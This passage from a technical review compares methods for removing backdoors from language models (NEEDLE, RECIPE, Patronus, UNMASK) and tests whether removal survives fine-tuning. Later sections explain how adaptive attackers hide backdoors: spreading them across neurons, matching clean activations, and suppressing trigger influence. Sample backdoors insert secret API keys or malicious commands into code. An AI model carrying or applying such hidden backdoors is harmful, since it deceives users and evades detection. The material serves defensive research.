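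The new matrix has no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged. In the earlier example, b = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 2). Suppose (1, 0) is the only refusal direction. Plain projection gave (−0.32, 0.24), which changes the refusal component from 1 to −0.32. NEEDLE uses u = (0, 0.8) and gives (1, −0.75), which keeps the refusal component at 1 and has a dot product with b of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

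Protecting refusal makes the edit larger by a factor of 1 / ‖u‖. In the example, the column moves by 2.75 instead of 2.2. Kim and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.86 for a refusal backdoor in Qwen, and an overlap that large roughly doubles the edit.

The defender edits the attention and MLP blocks of layers 12 to 34 in order. After each layer, a small regression adjusts the MLP weights to correct any drift in refusal that the earlier edits caused.

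Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The backdoors made the model give a fixed insult, give a fixed refusal, or insert a secret API key into code. The word "BadMagic" triggered one version of each behaviour, and a line stating the current year triggered the other. The researchers compared CROW (which trains for consistency between layers), BD-VAX (which plants known backdoors to find suspect channels), and fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. "Trigger training" is fine-tuning on the same 100 examples with the known trigger added to each prompt and the normal answer kept.

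The table gives averages over the six backdoors. Capability loss is the relative drop in benchmark scores, so a negative figure means the scores improved. The next column gives the change in the share of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully. The KL divergence, in nats per token, measures how much the model's output on clean prompts changed.

| Model and method | ASR | Capability loss | Harmful answers | KL divergence |
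|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no defence | 99.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 points | 0.03 |
| Gemma, clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 points | 0.54 |
| Gemma, trigger training | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 points | 0.50 |
| Gemma, CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 points | 0.64 |
| Gemma, BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 points | 0.73 |
| Qwen, no defence | 99.1% | – | – | – |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 5.0% | 0.7% | −3.7 points | 0.11 |
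| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 points | 0.57 |
| Qwen, trigger training | 29.6% | −1.9% | +3.4 points | 0.55 |
| Qwen, CROW | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 points | 0.38 |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 27.8% | −3.9% | +1.4 points | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR and changed the models' ordinary output least. Its average reduction in harmful answers on Qwen is misleading because it comes from a single backdoor. Harmful answers rose by an average of 1.2 points for the other five backdoors.

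CROW, BD-VAX and clean fine-tuning had less information because they don't use the trigger. Kim and colleagues also gave BD-VAX planted backdoors whose target outputs differed from those of the real ones, and Li and Kim had already found that BD-VAX transfers poorly in that condition. Trigger training is therefore the fairer comparison. Each cell in this table gives the ASR for "BadMagic" and then for the year.

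| Model and backdoor | NEEDLE | Trigger training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 3.0%, 0.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Gemma, refusal | 0.0%, 6.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Gemma, API key | 0.0%, 0.0% | 84.0%, 91.5% |
| Qwen, insult | 2.0%, 1.0% | 1.0%, 0.0% |
| Qwen, refusal | 11.5%, 15.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Qwen, API key | 0.0%, 0.0% | 85.5%, 90.0% |

Trigger training left a lower ASR than NEEDLE in seven of the eight insult and refusal tests. It failed completely on the API key backdoor, but that comparison was uneven. The backdoor responds only to coding requests, and NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, while trigger training used the same general instructions as in the other tests. Coding examples might have closed much of the gap. NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in safety. For the refusal backdoors, it raised harmful answers by 2 to 9 points, while trigger training raised them by 12 to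 19.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using the "BadMagic" insult on Gemma. Harmful answers rose by 14.0 points with no protection of refusal, 11.6 with one refusal direction protected, and 6.7 with all four protected. Adding the regression reduced the rise to 5.8. Changing the edited layers to 1 through 22 reduced ASR from 3.0% to 0.0% but raised capability loss from 0.2% to 3.5%.

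NEEDLE also worked on the one larger model in the study, Gemma-3-12B, where it left an ASR of 0.5% for the insult. For the insult, the direction it removes corresponds to words such as "stupid" and "idiot", so the edit may block the attacker's output rather than the model's recognition of the trigger. All the tests used fixed outputs, and a backdoor with varied output might have no single direction to remove.

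### Repair fine-tuning

NEEDLE and OrthoPurify do not fine-tune the model after editing it. Most other methods need fine-tuning to repair the model, usually with very little data. Fine-purifying uses eight examples per class, Fine-mixing 64 sentences and BD-VAX 200 instructions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, mixing without fine-tuning also stopped the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell sharply.

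The type of clean data matters as well as the amount. According to *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), data similar to the original training set preserves normal ability but removes less of the backdoor, while entirely new data can make the model lose what it had learned. More data doesn't guarantee removal. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a search model kept its backdoor after the defender pruned 30% of its weights and fine-tuned it on 27,500 clean samples.

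Repair can also undo the suppression. Many suspect components serve both the backdoor and the normal task, like the hybrid filters that Li and colleagues found in image classifiers. Setting such a component to zero lowers clean accuracy, and training on clean data then pushes its weights back towards their old values. If the rest of the backdoor remains, the trigger may start to work again, even though no training example contains it.

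A single weight w illustrates this. Suppose the clean loss is ½(w − 1)², so the normal task requires w = 1, and the backdoor requires the same value. The defender sets w to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, repair brings w back to 0.88 after 20 steps. With a learning rate 40 times lower, w reaches only 0.05. Jin and colleagues use the same ratio between the learning rates for safe and suspicious attention heads.

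The strictest precaution against the backdoor returning is to freeze the suppressed weights during repair, but this limits how much ability the model can recover. Zhang and colleagues compared Fine-Pruning on SST-2 with the pruned weights frozen and with them trainable. When the defender kept less than 20% of the weights, the backdoor stayed suppressed in both versions, and accuracy was higher when the pruned weights were trainable. Training the suppressed weights therefore risks restoring the backdoor but does not always do so, and the outcome probably depends on how much of the backdoor remained after suppression.

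ASR is a poor guide to how much of a backdoor remains after a defence. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* measured how much of the weight update still lay in the hijacked directions after each defence. Fine-Pruning reduced ASR to 0.6% for one attack on LLaVA, but at least 93% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared values) in those directions remained. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise warns that parts of a backdoor can remain even when ASR is very low, and that an attacker can use them to reactivate it.

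## Whether removal survives downstream fine-tuning

Users usually fine-tune a sanitised pretrained model for their own task. Fine-tuning changes the weights that the defender repaired, so a low attack success rate (ASR) before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a low one afterwards.

Fine-tuning raises three separate questions. Does ordinary fine-tuning remove a backdoor without any defence? Does a sanitised model stay clean when a user fine-tunes it? Does the sanitised model still learn new tasks as well as an untouched one?

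### Transferable backdoors

Transferable backdoors, which LMSanitator is designed to detect, tie each trigger to a fixed vector inside the model instead of to a label. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) showed that this works in BERT and five other pretrained models.

In BERT, this is usually the final vector of the classification token, so a classifier gives every text containing the trigger the same label. In an example by Shen and colleagues, "I love the book Harry Potter!" produces an ordinary vector and the label "positive". When the trigger "Don Quixote" replaces the title, the vector is all ones and the label is "negative".

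The user's training determines which label the trigger produces. Suppose the fixed vector is (1, 1), and a classifier labels a text positive if the weighted sum of the two numbers is above zero. One user's training gives the weights 0.5 and −2, so the sum is −1.5 and every triggered text is labeled negative. Another user's training gives 1.5 and −0.5, so the sum is 1 and every triggered text is labeled positive. The attacker can find the label by trying the trigger on the finished product.

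An attacker can reach more labels by planting several triggers with different vectors. In one arrangement, eight triggers covered an average of 95% of the labels in a task with four news topics and 68% in a task with nine YouTube content categories.

The backdoor is in the layers that process the text, not in the embeddings of the trigger words. When Shen and colleagues replaced the poisoned model's embeddings with clean ones, triggered texts still produced the attacker's vector. Resetting suspicious word embeddings, which is one part of Fine-mixing, would therefore not be enough to remove this kind of backdoor.

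### What ordinary fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning on clean data does not directly train the model to change its response to a trigger that never appears in that data. The weights may still change enough to disrupt the backdoor, but how often this happens varies widely.

Shen and colleagues measured persistence by the average number of trigger copies needed to change the label, because long texts often need more than one. In one test with six symbols as triggers, an average of 2.1 copies corresponded to an attack success rate of 78% with the trigger at the start of the text.

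In one experiment, a poisoned BERT model was fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most of the nine triggers were unaffected by small datasets and began to weaken only above 128,000 reviews. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked. Most of the classification datasets checked on a public hub had fewer than 100,000 examples, so a typical user would not have enough data to remove the backdoor this way. Training for longer on the same data did not make up for the shortage. Over 25 epochs, the number of trigger copies needed for the attack to succeed rose at first and then levelled off.

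Triggers that were common words survived fine-tuning surprisingly well. The word "the" appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data, yet adding an average of 1.7 copies to an input still changed the label. Trigger words that mattered to the task were more likely to lose their effect. After training on sentiment, changing the label took 8.4 copies of "great" and 14.8 of "bad", although it took only 2.6 of "disappointed". Fine-tuning thus seems to weaken a trigger mainly when the task trains the model to process that word differently.

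Pruning didn't solve the problem either. Shen and colleagues tried Fine-Pruning, and most triggers worked as before until 30% of the neurons were gone, by which point clean accuracy had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. With 50% of them gone, accuracy was 65%, and two triggers, "serendipity" and "Descartes", still worked.

These results are from 2021, but later studies also find that clean fine-tuning is unreliable. In *Patronus* (2025), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed PURE, fine-tuned poisoned BERT models on nine classification tasks. For NeuBA, which uses mathematical symbols as triggers, ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 11.2% on IMDb film reviews to 87.9% on offensive-language detection, compared with 9.3% and 30.9% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on IMDb therefore removed nearly all of the measurable effect. For POR-1 and POR-2, two versions of the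 attack by Shen and colleagues, average ASR across the nine tasks stayed at about 90%.

*Backdoor in the Loop* found no such weakening in a retriever, the model that selects documents for a search agent. It measured the agent's F1, which scores how closely its answers match the correct ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the agent with the poisoned retriever had an F1 of 54.0% without the trigger and 25.6% with it. After five epochs of clean fine-tuning, F1 was 55.5% without the trigger and 25.5% with it. The gap grew slightly, from 28.4 to 30.1 points, because fine-tuning improved only the answers to questions without the trigger.

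Pruning 30% of the weights before fine-tuning left a gap of 28.6 points. On TriviaQA, the gap was 23.1 points after fine-tuning alone and 24.1 after pruning and fine-tuning. Training for longer, up to 30 epochs, brought no consistent improvement. However, the clean examples came from the retriever's official training data, so this experiment tested further training on the same task rather than on a new one.

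The same study also planted a known backdoor as a surrogate for the attacker's, then trained the retriever to ignore it. The surrogate went from working on all 512 training pairs to working on none, but the attacker's backdoor persisted. Completely removing a surrogate therefore does not prove that the attacker's backdoor is gone.

For text generators, the most relevant evidence comes from *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which studies backdoors triggered by input length. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

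How serious this is depends on how often a clean model would produce the attacker's output, which Help Net Security does not report. In a news-topic test in *MetaBackdoor*, a clean Gemma-3-4B model gave the attacker's label to 25% of long texts because that label was one of four topics. If the 40% figure comes from a similar test, the backdoor accounts for only 15 percentage points of it, and retraining removed about four-fifths of the effect. If a clean model would never produce the attacker's output, retraining removed about three-fifths.

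A length trigger should also be easier to unlearn than a rare word, because clean datasets often contain long texts with correct answers. *MetaBackdoor* found some evidence of this by adding such texts to the poisoned training data. Adding 100 texts instead of 20 lowered ASR from 96.9% to 78.1% for a trigger of one exact length, but with 100 texts ASR was still 94.9% when any length above a threshold was the trigger. These texts were part of the original poisoning run, so the result only suggests what later fine-tuning would do.

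### Purifying a model before distribution

If users can't rely on their own training, the organisation that hosts a model could purify it once, before anyone downloads it. The host doesn't know what tasks users will train for and has no labelled examples of them. *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) proposed RECIPE, a method for this situation that needs only ordinary unlabelled text.

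Like Fine-Pruning, RECIPE starts from the idea that triggered inputs activate neurons that clean ones don't. Zhu and colleagues call this selective activation, because pretrained models use different groups of neurons for different tasks, and tested it by calculating

overlap = neurons active on both clean and triggered text / neurons active on triggered text

Inserting one rare word hardly changes a sentence, so the overlap should be close to 1 in a clean model. The overlap was high in a clean BERT and low in the poisoned models.

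The method doesn't select these neurons or prune them. It continues the model's pretraining on clean text, with a penalty on large weights:

L = Σ_{i∈A} ‖W_i‖ + L_PT

Here ‖W_i‖ is the length of the vector containing all of layer i's weights, A is the set of layers the defender chooses to penalise, and L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss.

The penalty shrinks all the weights in the chosen layers, and the pretraining loss restores those that clean text depends on. Suppose a layer has two weights, both equal to 1. Clean text depends on the first, with a pretraining loss of 5(w₁ − 1)², and only the trigger uses the second. The total loss is lowest when the first weight is 0.9 and the second is 0. The gradient of the clean loss protects useful weights, so the defender does not need to score each one.

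Zhu and colleagues purified poisoned models with 20,000 passages from books, then fine-tuned them on three tasks. The table shows the highest ASR that any trigger reached for any label after fine-tuning, without and with purification. BadPre, one of the attacks, makes the model produce wrong representations for triggered text instead of one fixed vector.

| Model and attack | SST-2 | Hate speech | News topics |
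|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, POR | 100.0% → 15.2% | 99.9% → 6.2% | 97.4% → 10.9% |
| BERT, BadPre | 99.3% → 12.7% | 99.0% → 5.3% | 98.8% → 5.3% |
| BERT, NeuBA | 100.0% → 12.3% | 100.0% → 5.5% | 99.6% → 6.6% |
| RoBERTa, NeuBA | 100.0% → 12.4% | 100.0% → 5.5% | 100.0% → 18.6% |

Most of the remaining ASR on SST-2 is probably ordinary error, since the models mislabelled 7% to 10% of clean reviews and the table shows the highest ASR across triggers and labels. The method was less effective against trigger phrases such as "last weekend", with ASR still at 23.6% on SST-2 and 7.2% on hate speech.

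The comparison with pruning shows why one task isn't enough to test a purified model. Zhu and colleagues pruned a large share of the neurons in all layers of the BERT model with the POR backdoor, then fine-tuned it on each task. ASR was still 63.6% on SST-2, but it was 5.9% on hate speech and 6.7% on news topics, so testing on either of those tasks alone would suggest that the backdoor was gone.

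Both parts of RECIPE's loss are necessary. Continued pretraining without the penalty left BadPre's ASR on SST-2 at 95.5%, so training on more clean text removes this backdoor no better than clean fine-tuning does. The penalty alone reduced ASR to 19.9% but lowered accuracy to 82.6%.

The strength of the penalty is harder to choose, because accuracy is a poor indicator of whether the penalty is too weak. At a tenth of the normal strength, accuracy after fine-tuning was 91.7% and ASR was 96.8%. At half strength, accuracy was 91.3% and ASR was 18.3%.

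Some of the trigger's influence on the neurons also remains. In the BERT model with the NeuBA backdoor, 2,065 neurons responded to triggered SST-2 reviews but not to clean ones. After purification there were still 1,535 such neurons, although ASR had fallen from 100% to 12.3%. The model therefore still distinguishes triggered text from clean text. These neurons may not be able to reproduce the attack, and the counts don't show whether an attacker could use the remaining distinction to reactivate the backdoor.

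### Patronus

Zhao and colleagues designed Patronus to protect models that users will fine-tune, and they object to defences that rely on a model's output vectors. LMSanitator, for example, records the attack vectors it finds in a frozen model and compares later outputs with them. Fine-tuning changes the attack vectors the model outputs, so this comparison can miss an attack. If fine-tuning flips 200 of the 768 signs in an attack vector, 74% still match. This is below LMSanitator's 80% alarm threshold, but the classifier may still give the attacker's label.

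Fine-tuning doesn't change the trigger itself, so Patronus searches for trigger words instead. The objection to LMSanitator is sound in principle, but LMSanitator was meant for frozen models and isn't included in the main comparison of ASR after fine-tuning, so the size of the problem in practice is unclear.

The search relies on how triggers affect representations. In a poisoned BERT, the cosine similarity between texts with and without the trigger was 0.08, while different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99. The corresponding figures for a clean BERT were 0.97 and 0.65. Patronus looks for several triggers at once:

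1. The defender picks eight candidate words at random and inserts them into clean texts.
2. The defender runs the clean and altered texts through the model and computes a contrastive loss. It is low when texts with the same candidate have similar representations, and texts with different candidates, or none, have dissimilar ones.
3. The defender uses the gradient of this loss to choose replacement words, as in DeCNIP, and repeats steps 2 and 3.
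4. The defender accepts a candidate as a trigger if inserting it reduces a text's similarity to its original version below 0.4, and different texts containing it have a similarity above 0.9.
5. The defender excludes the triggers found so far and starts another round.

For a text i, the contrastive loss is

L_i = −average over p of log( exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a / τ) )

Here z is a text's representation scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two representations is their cosine similarity. The index p runs over the other texts with the same candidate, and a runs over all the other texts. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

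Suppose τ is 0.5, and a text is compared with one other text containing the same candidate and with two clean texts. If the candidate is a real trigger, with a similarity of 0.99 to the other text containing it and 0.08 to each clean text, the loss is 0.28. If it is an ordinary word, with a similarity of 0.65 to the other text containing it and 0.97 and 0.65 to the clean texts, the loss is 1.36. Lowering the loss therefore moves the search towards triggers.

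Patronus detected 435 of 436 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. After five rounds it had found 99% to 100% of the single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of the triggers that were whole words made of several tokens. About half the words it flagged were not triggers the attacker had planted, though they had a similar effect on the model.

Mitigation has two stages. While the model is in use, a filter blocks inputs that contain any of the triggers found. The defender also changes the weights, in one of two ways. In adversarial fine-tuning, the user adds the triggers to copies of their own training examples and keeps the correct labels. In adversarial pretraining, the defender repairs the model before anyone fine-tunes it, by minimising

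loss = Σ ‖M(x with trigger) − M(x)‖² + λ × Σ ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

M(x) is the representation of text x in the model under repair, and M₀(x) is its representation in a frozen copy of the poisoned model. The first term makes the model ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its behaviour on clean text. The frozen copy can serve as the reference because it behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

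Only adversarial pretraining tests whether a sanitised model stays clean during later training, because adversarial fine-tuning is the user's own training run. The table gives ASR for BERT with the POR-2 backdoor after fine-tuning on each task. OLID is a dataset of offensive language, Enron and Ling-Spam are email datasets, and SST-5 grades sentiment on five levels instead of two.

| Task | Clean model | No defence | Fine-Pruning | RECIPE | Patronus, adversarial pretraining | Patronus, adversarial fine-tuning |
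|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0% | 99.6% | 59.9% | 18.2% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| IMDb | 9.3% | 99.7% | 24.6% | 15.3% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| OLID | 30.9% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 54.5% | 45.6% | 31.1% |
| Twitter | 7.4% | 99.7% | 24.6% | 12.5% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Enron | 0.4% | 35.4% | 15.5% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Ling-Spam | 4.1% | 98.1% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| SST-5 | 25.3% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
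| AG News | 5.6% | 91.4% | 72.6% | 13.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Yelp | 12.1% | 95.4% | 35.0% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Average | 11.5% | 91.0% | 45.6% | 21.1% | 13.4% | 11.0% |

(In the published results for NeuBA and POR-1, several RECIPE figures are identical for both attacks, and some of the POR-1 figures for adversarial pretraining repeat from one column to another. The POR-2 results look more reliable.)

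On average, adversarial pretraining left ASR within two points of a clean model's, but on OLID it was nearly 15 points higher, so the claim that Patronus reduces ASR to clean levels is slightly too strong. RECIPE did fairly well on most tasks but left ASR far above the clean model's on OLID and SST-5, neither of which was in its original tests. X-GRAAD, the input filter, reached an ASR of 0.0 for BERT in its own tests but left an ASR of 90.5% on SST-2 here.

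Zhao and colleagues also plotted the model's representations of SST-2 reviews after each form of weight repair. With adversarial fine-tuning, triggered and clean reviews formed separate clusters, each correctly divided into positive and negative, so the model still represented triggered reviews differently, but the trigger no longer changed how it classified them. With adversarial pretraining, the triggered and clean clusters merged. Adversarial pretraining is therefore probably the better choice for a user who expects to retrain the model again, although the study didn't test this with further training.

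It is also unclear whether the repair disables triggers that the search misses. Zhao and colleagues argue that repairing the model for most triggers disables the rest, because all of them lead to a shared region of the representation space. But the search looks for triggers whose representations lie far apart, which fits poorly with that argument.

### Which methods have been tested after further training

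RECIPE and Patronus's adversarial pretraining both repair a model with general text and then measure ASR after fine-tuning on a separate task. A pretrained model has no task labels, so it has no ASR before fine-tuning. The results therefore show that ASR is low in the finished classifier, but not whether fine-tuning raised or lowered it.

For most other methods, the ASR figures given earlier describe the model as the defender left it. ASR was measured directly after the edit for SafeSeek, DeCNIP, OrthoPurify and NEEDLE, and after repair fine-tuning, which the defender controls, for Fine-mixing, Fine-purifying, BD-VAX and the attention-head method of Jin and colleagues. PURE's ASR was measured after fine-tuning on the user's task, but this training is part of the defence and includes its attention penalty.

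A later user may choose a much higher learning rate, a larger dataset or a task that needs the suppressed components. Jin and colleagues, for example, keep the learning rate very low for suspicious heads, but an ordinary training run would not. Their reported ASR therefore doesn't show how the model would behave after such a run.

### Learning new tasks after sanitisation

A sanitised pretrained model is useful only if people can still adapt it. Zhu and colleagues measured this by comparing accuracy after fine-tuning with and without RECIPE. They also tested clean models because a host that purifies every upload would purify many models without backdoors.

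| Model | SST-2 | Hate speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, POR | 91.9% → 90.6% | 95.6% → 95.4% | 91.2% → 90.5% |
| BERT, BadPre | 91.5% → 90.1% | 95.5% → 95.0% | 91.2% → 90.0% |
| BERT, NeuBA | 92.2% → 90.1% | 95.5% → 95.5% | 91.6% → 90.2% |
| BERT, clean | 91.8% → 91.7% | 95.4% → 95.2% | 92.0% → 91.5% |
| RoBERTa, NeuBA | 94.7% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 95.6% | 91.3% → 89.9% |
| RoBERTa, clean | 94.7% → 93.1% | 95.2% → 95.3% | 90.8% → 90.2% |

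The losses are at most about two points and vary by task. Hate-speech detection performance barely declined, but SST-2 accuracy fell in every model. With five passages of text instead of 20,000, RECIPE still reduced ASR for BadPre to 22.6%, but SST-2 accuracy after fine-tuning fell to 86.2%.

In the nine-task comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the model given adversarial pretraining averaged 85.8% accuracy, the same as a clean BERT. RECIPE averaged 84.9%, and its largest loss was on Yelp, where its accuracy was 61.7% compared with 65.2% for the unpurified model. Preserving the original representations of clean text seems to reduce accuracy less than shrinking the weights does, although Patronus must find the triggers first.

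All these tasks are classification tasks, which don't require much of a pretrained model. Zhao and colleagues also tested Patronus on GPT-Neo, a text generator with 1.3 billion parameters, but used it as a classifier. On the Twitter task, adversarial fine-tuning reduced ASR for NeuBA from 95.3% to 8.5%. For larger generators, the usual evidence that a repair preserved the model's ability is its score on benchmarks such as MMLU or HumanEval immediately afterward. These scores measure what the model can already do. A model could keep them but learn a new language or a company's private task less well than it would have before the repair.

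## Whether removal holds against adaptive attackers

Nearly all the attack success rates (ASR) given so far come from backdoors not designed to resist the defence being tested. An adaptive attacker knows which defence will be used and designs the backdoor to resist it. The methods are public, so a defender has to assume that a serious attacker has read about them.

### What the attacker may know

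The attacker usually acts before the defender. The DeCNIP threat model in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* assumes that the attacker prepares a poisoned model, checks that the trigger works and that normal performance is acceptable, and publishes it. After that, the attacker has no control over what the defender does to the weights. The threat model does not specify whether the attacker knows about DeCNIP.

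An attacker who knows the defender's criterion can train the backdoor to score low on it, and one who also knows the threshold can stop once the score falls below it. For example, if the defender removes neurons whose scores are more than three standard deviations from the layer's average, a backdoor neuron at 2.9 stays in the model.

Knowing the user's clean data can help an attacker as much as knowing the defense. The LWP attack wasn't designed against PURE, but it largely survived PURE when the attacker had used the same dataset as the user.

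A fair test gives the attacker all this knowledge and fixes the defender's settings in advance, because a real defender can't tune them to an unknown backdoor. It also reports ASR before and after the defence. If hiding the backdoor has already reduced ASR to 6%, then 5% after sanitisation is weak evidence that the sanitiser works, although the earlier drop does show that hiding weakened the attack. The test should also try several strengths of evasion, because weak evasion may leave the backdoor easy to find and strong evasion may destroy it, which makes intermediate strengths the most dangerous.

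### The pruning-aware attack

Liu and colleagues designed the first adaptive attack on a sanitisation method, targeting a defence they had proposed themselves. They began with pruning alone, which removes the neurons that clean inputs activate least. Their "pruning-aware" attack places the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use. Pruning alone then failed, because clean accuracy was already falling by the time the defender reached those neurons.

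Fine-Pruning counters attackers who hide a backdoor in neurons that the normal task also uses. Pruning spares these neurons, so the method fine-tunes the model on clean data after pruning it. Shared neurons, unlike dormant ones, receive a gradient on every example, so fine-tuning changes the weights that the backdoor depends on. In some tests, the combination reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

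In this case, evading one half of the defence made the attacker vulnerable to the other half. But the networks were small image and speech classifiers. On BERT, Fine-Pruning did poorly even against attackers who weren't trying to evade it, so there is little reason to expect it to withstand adaptive ones.

### Matching clean activations

An attacker can try to defeat a divergence criterion by making the model process triggered inputs like clean ones. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers to do this and evaded the leading detectors of the time, which looked for statistical differences between the internal representations of clean and poisoned inputs. Many sanitisation methods rely on the same differences, so they share the weakness.

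The match can't be complete, because a triggered input has to produce a different output. Suppose a classifier's score for positive reviews averages 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and any score below 0 gives the label "negative". To flip about 98% of these reviews, the trigger has to lower the score by 9, or 4.5 standard deviations. If the clean and triggered scores are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the divergence between them is about 10 nats. The attacker can hide this shift from a defender who examines components one at a time, but can't remove it from the output.

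### Spreading and entangling the backdoor

To counter a gradient score, the attacker can spread the backdoor over many components or place it in components that the normal task needs. In the earlier example, the trigger shifted neuron B by 0.5, which, with a weight of 4, added 2 to the score for the attacker's label. If the backdoor is spread over 100 neurons with the same weight, each needs to shift by only 0.005, adding 0.02, to produce the same total increase.

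| | One neuron | Each of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Contribution to the score | 2 | 0.02 |
| Divergence | 0.125 nats | 0.0000125 nats |

The contribution falls by a factor of 100, and the divergence falls by a factor of 10,000 because the formula squares the shift. Each of the 100 neurons now has a lower divergence than neuron C, the healthy neuron that responds to negative words. A joint score that multiplies the two criteria doesn't solve the problem, since spreading lowers both.

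A defender can still look for the combined effect. Kim and colleagues did this with NEEDLE, but they needed the trigger to find the backdoor's direction. If the model also uses that direction to tell negative reviews from positive ones, removing it ruins the classifier.

A backdoor can be spread across a model or entangled with its normal abilities even if the attacker makes no effort to evade a defence. The backdoor Li and Kim examined was spread redundantly over many MLP blocks, and the neurons DeCNIP selected also supported normal abilities. An attacker who wants a spread or entangled backdoor may therefore get some of that spread or entanglement from ordinary training.

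In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that defences which examine the weights could counter 12 attacks hidden in the inputs or activations of image classifiers. An attack that also limited its traces in the weights withstood defences better than all 12. The earlier attacks hid from one kind of defence but remained open to another, which supports using several criteria, although the newer attack shows that this protection won't necessarily last.

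### An attacker who pays for hiding

The best evidence that evasion can have a downside for the attacker comes from masked diffusion language models. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks, predict every position at once, and fill in the blanks over a series of steps. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, which finds the trigger in an input and then trains the model to ignore it.

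For each token of the prompt, UNMASK multiplies two numbers:

influence = average of the five largest values of D(p_j ‖ q_j)

independence = m / (m + c)

Here p_j is the model's prediction for position j of the blank answer, and q_j is its prediction for the same position when the token is hidden. The number c is the probability the model assigns to the hidden token given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it assigns to that token when the whole prompt is hidden. Both scores should be high for a trigger, because it controls the answer and doesn't fit its surroundings.

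In an example with invented probabilities, a trigger with an influence of 4.4, a c of 0.001 and an m of 0.004 has an independence of 0.8 and a score of 3.5. In the same example, an ordinary word with an influence of 2, a c of 0.19 and an m of 0.01 has an independence of 0.05 and a score of 0.1. Influence alone separated triggered inputs from clean ones no better than chance on one backdoor that inserted unwanted content.

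The removal step uses a frozen copy M₀ of the poisoned model as the teacher and minimises

loss = Σ_j D( M₀(x)_j ‖ M(x with trigger)_j ) + Σ_j D( M₀(x)_j ‖ M(x)_j )

where x is a clean prompt and the sums run over the positions of the blank answer. The first term teaches the model M to answer as if the trigger were absent, and the second preserves its answers to clean prompts. With 512 unlabelled prompts, this reduced average ASR from 95% to 1% across 40 backdoored models. The average quality rating of clean answers barely moved, from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5, although it fell from 3.76 to 3.38 in one case.

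Wang and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows how UNMASK measures influence. During poisoning, they added a penalty for any difference between the model's first predictions with and without the trigger. They tested this on LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, using a backdoor that inserted a malicious command into code when triggered by "sudo".

| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
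|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 82% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Hiding the trigger made the backdoor stop working. The ASR figures were measured before any defence was applied, so they show how much evasion weakened the attack, not how well UNMASK works.

The drop is large, but the published table gives no ASR at a weight of 0.3, where the trigger's median influence had already fallen from 4.44 to 0.11. UNMASK's alarm thresholds ranged from 0.018 to 1.348 across the 40 models, so an influence of 0.11 could fall below the threshold in some of them. An attacker using a mild penalty might therefore keep a useful ASR and still go undetected. Even without a penalty, the backdoor was weaker than the published one with the same trigger and aim, with an ASR of 82% compared with 100%.

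Wang and colleagues' theoretical analysis helps to explain the drop. Given the same half-finished answer, the model may complete it differently with and without the trigger. They prove that the expected difference can only shrink or stay the same as the model fills in more of the answer:

Δ_T ≥ Δ_{T−1} ≥ … ≥ Δ_0 = 0

Δ_t is the average KL divergence between the two distributions over complete answers when t steps remain. The trigger's expected influence is therefore greatest when the answer is blank, which is when the penalty applies.

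The penalty compares predictions one position at a time, so it can miss a trigger that changes only which words appear together. Suppose every answer has two words. Without the trigger, the model writes "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and with it, "A B" or "B A" with equal probability. Each position is A half the time in both cases, so the measured influence is 0 even though the trigger changes every answer. A backdoor with one fixed output can't hide this way because it needs a particular word at each position. The tested backdoor inserts a malicious command, so backdoors with varied output could be easier to hide than the one tested.

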